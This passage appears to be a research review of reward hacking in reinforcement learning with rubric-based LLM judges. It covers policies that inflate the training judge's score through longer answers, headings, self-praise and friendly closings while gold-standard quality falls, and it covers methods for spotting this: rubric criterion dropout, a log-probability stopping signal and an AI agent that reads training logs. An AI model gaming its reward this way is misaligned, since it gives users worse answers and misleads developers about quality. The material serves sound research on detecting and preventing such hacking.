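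*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a second Scale AI team, reports the same divergence with a different checker. The team trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold standard. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the gold score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

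The team argues that a fixed bias in the gold judge could not make the curve fall, because it would shift the whole curve up or down. This is correct, but as the team acknowledges, the gold judge's errors could also change as the policy's writing changes. The outputs are therefore better evidence. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

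### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To separate rubric errors from judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical policy with the one trained by the strong judge, on 500 questions. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4%. The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

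| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. By weight, 90% of the criteria reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% concern errors or other things to avoid. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 52% to 50%. The answers also became nearly three times as long, which Shan and Shao call verbosity exploitation.

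A better judge reduced the damage. In a comparison by GPT-5.4 without a rubric, the medical policy's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Gupta and Joshi conclude that researchers have to measure judge error and rubric error separately, because a better judge fixes only judge error. They also cite *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which better rubrics helped. Policies trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0.

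The ratings without a rubric have their own bias, though. The panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Within a question, answers that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but almost the same share of their claims were false. A long answer can therefore lose points for correctness even when its claims are no less reliable on average. Human raters would have to judge whether the longer answer serves a patient better, but the comparison with experts covered only individual criteria.

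The results on HealthBench's questions suggest that the rubrics matter. Physicians wrote those rubrics, and 22.5% of their weight concerns things to avoid. On these questions, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and the two kinds of judging agreed more often. The questions differ too, so this doesn't prove that adding avoidance criteria would solve the problem.

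Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make incomplete rubrics harder to exploit by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All outputs in a GRPO group lose the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. For the largest policy, dropping about half raised the average gold score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But the science run without dropping had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it then would have helped more. Dropping criteria also can't add ones the rubric is missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

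### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

A developer who wants to stop at the right time needs a signal other than the judge's score, and running a panel throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which requires no other model. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to every test question with the rubric in its instructions. The developer then computes how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

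gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write more like it would with the rubric, even when the rubric is absent.

The answers written with the rubric are a good target because the policy does far better when it can see the criteria. On medical questions, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, its score never rose above 0.38 during training with the weak judge. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score during training at 0.91 to 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. For medical policies of three sizes, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13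 points below its peak on a 100-point scale. Stopping at the peak of the weak judge's score would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

Although the gap can warn of errors by the judge, it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero while the panel, rating without a rubric, found the policy's answers getting worse.

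### Planting a known bias

All these experiments use another model to estimate true quality. Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, add the bias themselves in a training environment called CHERRL. One judge produces the clean score by rating an output against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 if it finds that feature. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

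They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each, they planted four biases, one per run, favouring particular words, a three-part format, friendly closing phrases and self-praise. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs that have the favoured feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The average bonus is half the share of all outputs with the feature, so this onset measures the feature's spread rather than a fall in quality.

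| Task and favoured feature | Onset of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, friendly closings | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

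The policy never exploited the bias in the other two settings, which were friendly closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

The odds ratio measures how closely a feature is associated with real quality during the first 60 steps. It is the odds that a good output has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, where good means a clean score above 0.5. If 20% of good outputs and 10% of poor ones have the feature, the ratio is 0.25 ÷ 0.11, or 2.25. Features with higher ratios tended to spread earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between ratio and onset over the six runs. A plausible reason is that training for quality already reinforces features that accompany good answers, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus.

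This is troubling for validation because rewarding such features, like rewarding length, also raises a judge's agreement with experts. A policy may therefore first exploit the biases that an audit is least likely to reveal. But six runs are few, and how often the policy wrote each feature could explain some of the result. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, how often the policy wrote a pattern helped determine when exploitation began.

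A larger bias also led to an earlier onset for particular words on HealthBench, at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0 compared with step 133 with a bonus of 0.3. A larger bonus did not make the three-part format spread faster once it had started to spread, perhaps because the format was hard for the policy to write. When asked for it directly, the policy succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

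Hacking also reduced what the policies learned. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, some of the hacked policies scored about the same as the original, so a developer who relied on that benchmark could have missed the damage.

The clean score is also a model's judgment. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their grades differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average. This supports using the clean score as a reference, although it still contains any bias the clean judge had.

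### Detecting hacking from training logs

Developers can't separate the two parts of a real judge's score, so Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for hacking in ordinary training logs. The agent has access to the prompts, outputs, total scores and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late outputs to guess which feature the policy is exploiting, then counts that feature at several training steps to narrow down when it began to spread.

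The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs and misplaced the onset by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the three-part format, which spread so gradually that its estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined samples from each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and access to the scores did not help. Comparing early and late outputs therefore seems to matter most.

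The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it routinely. But all six test runs contained hacking, so its false alarm rate can't be estimated from them. The planted features were also mostly visible on the surface and appeared one at a time. Answers that gradually become longer and less accurate while meeting more of an incomplete rubric would be harder to recognise as hacking, because their higher scores partly reflect criteria they actually meet.
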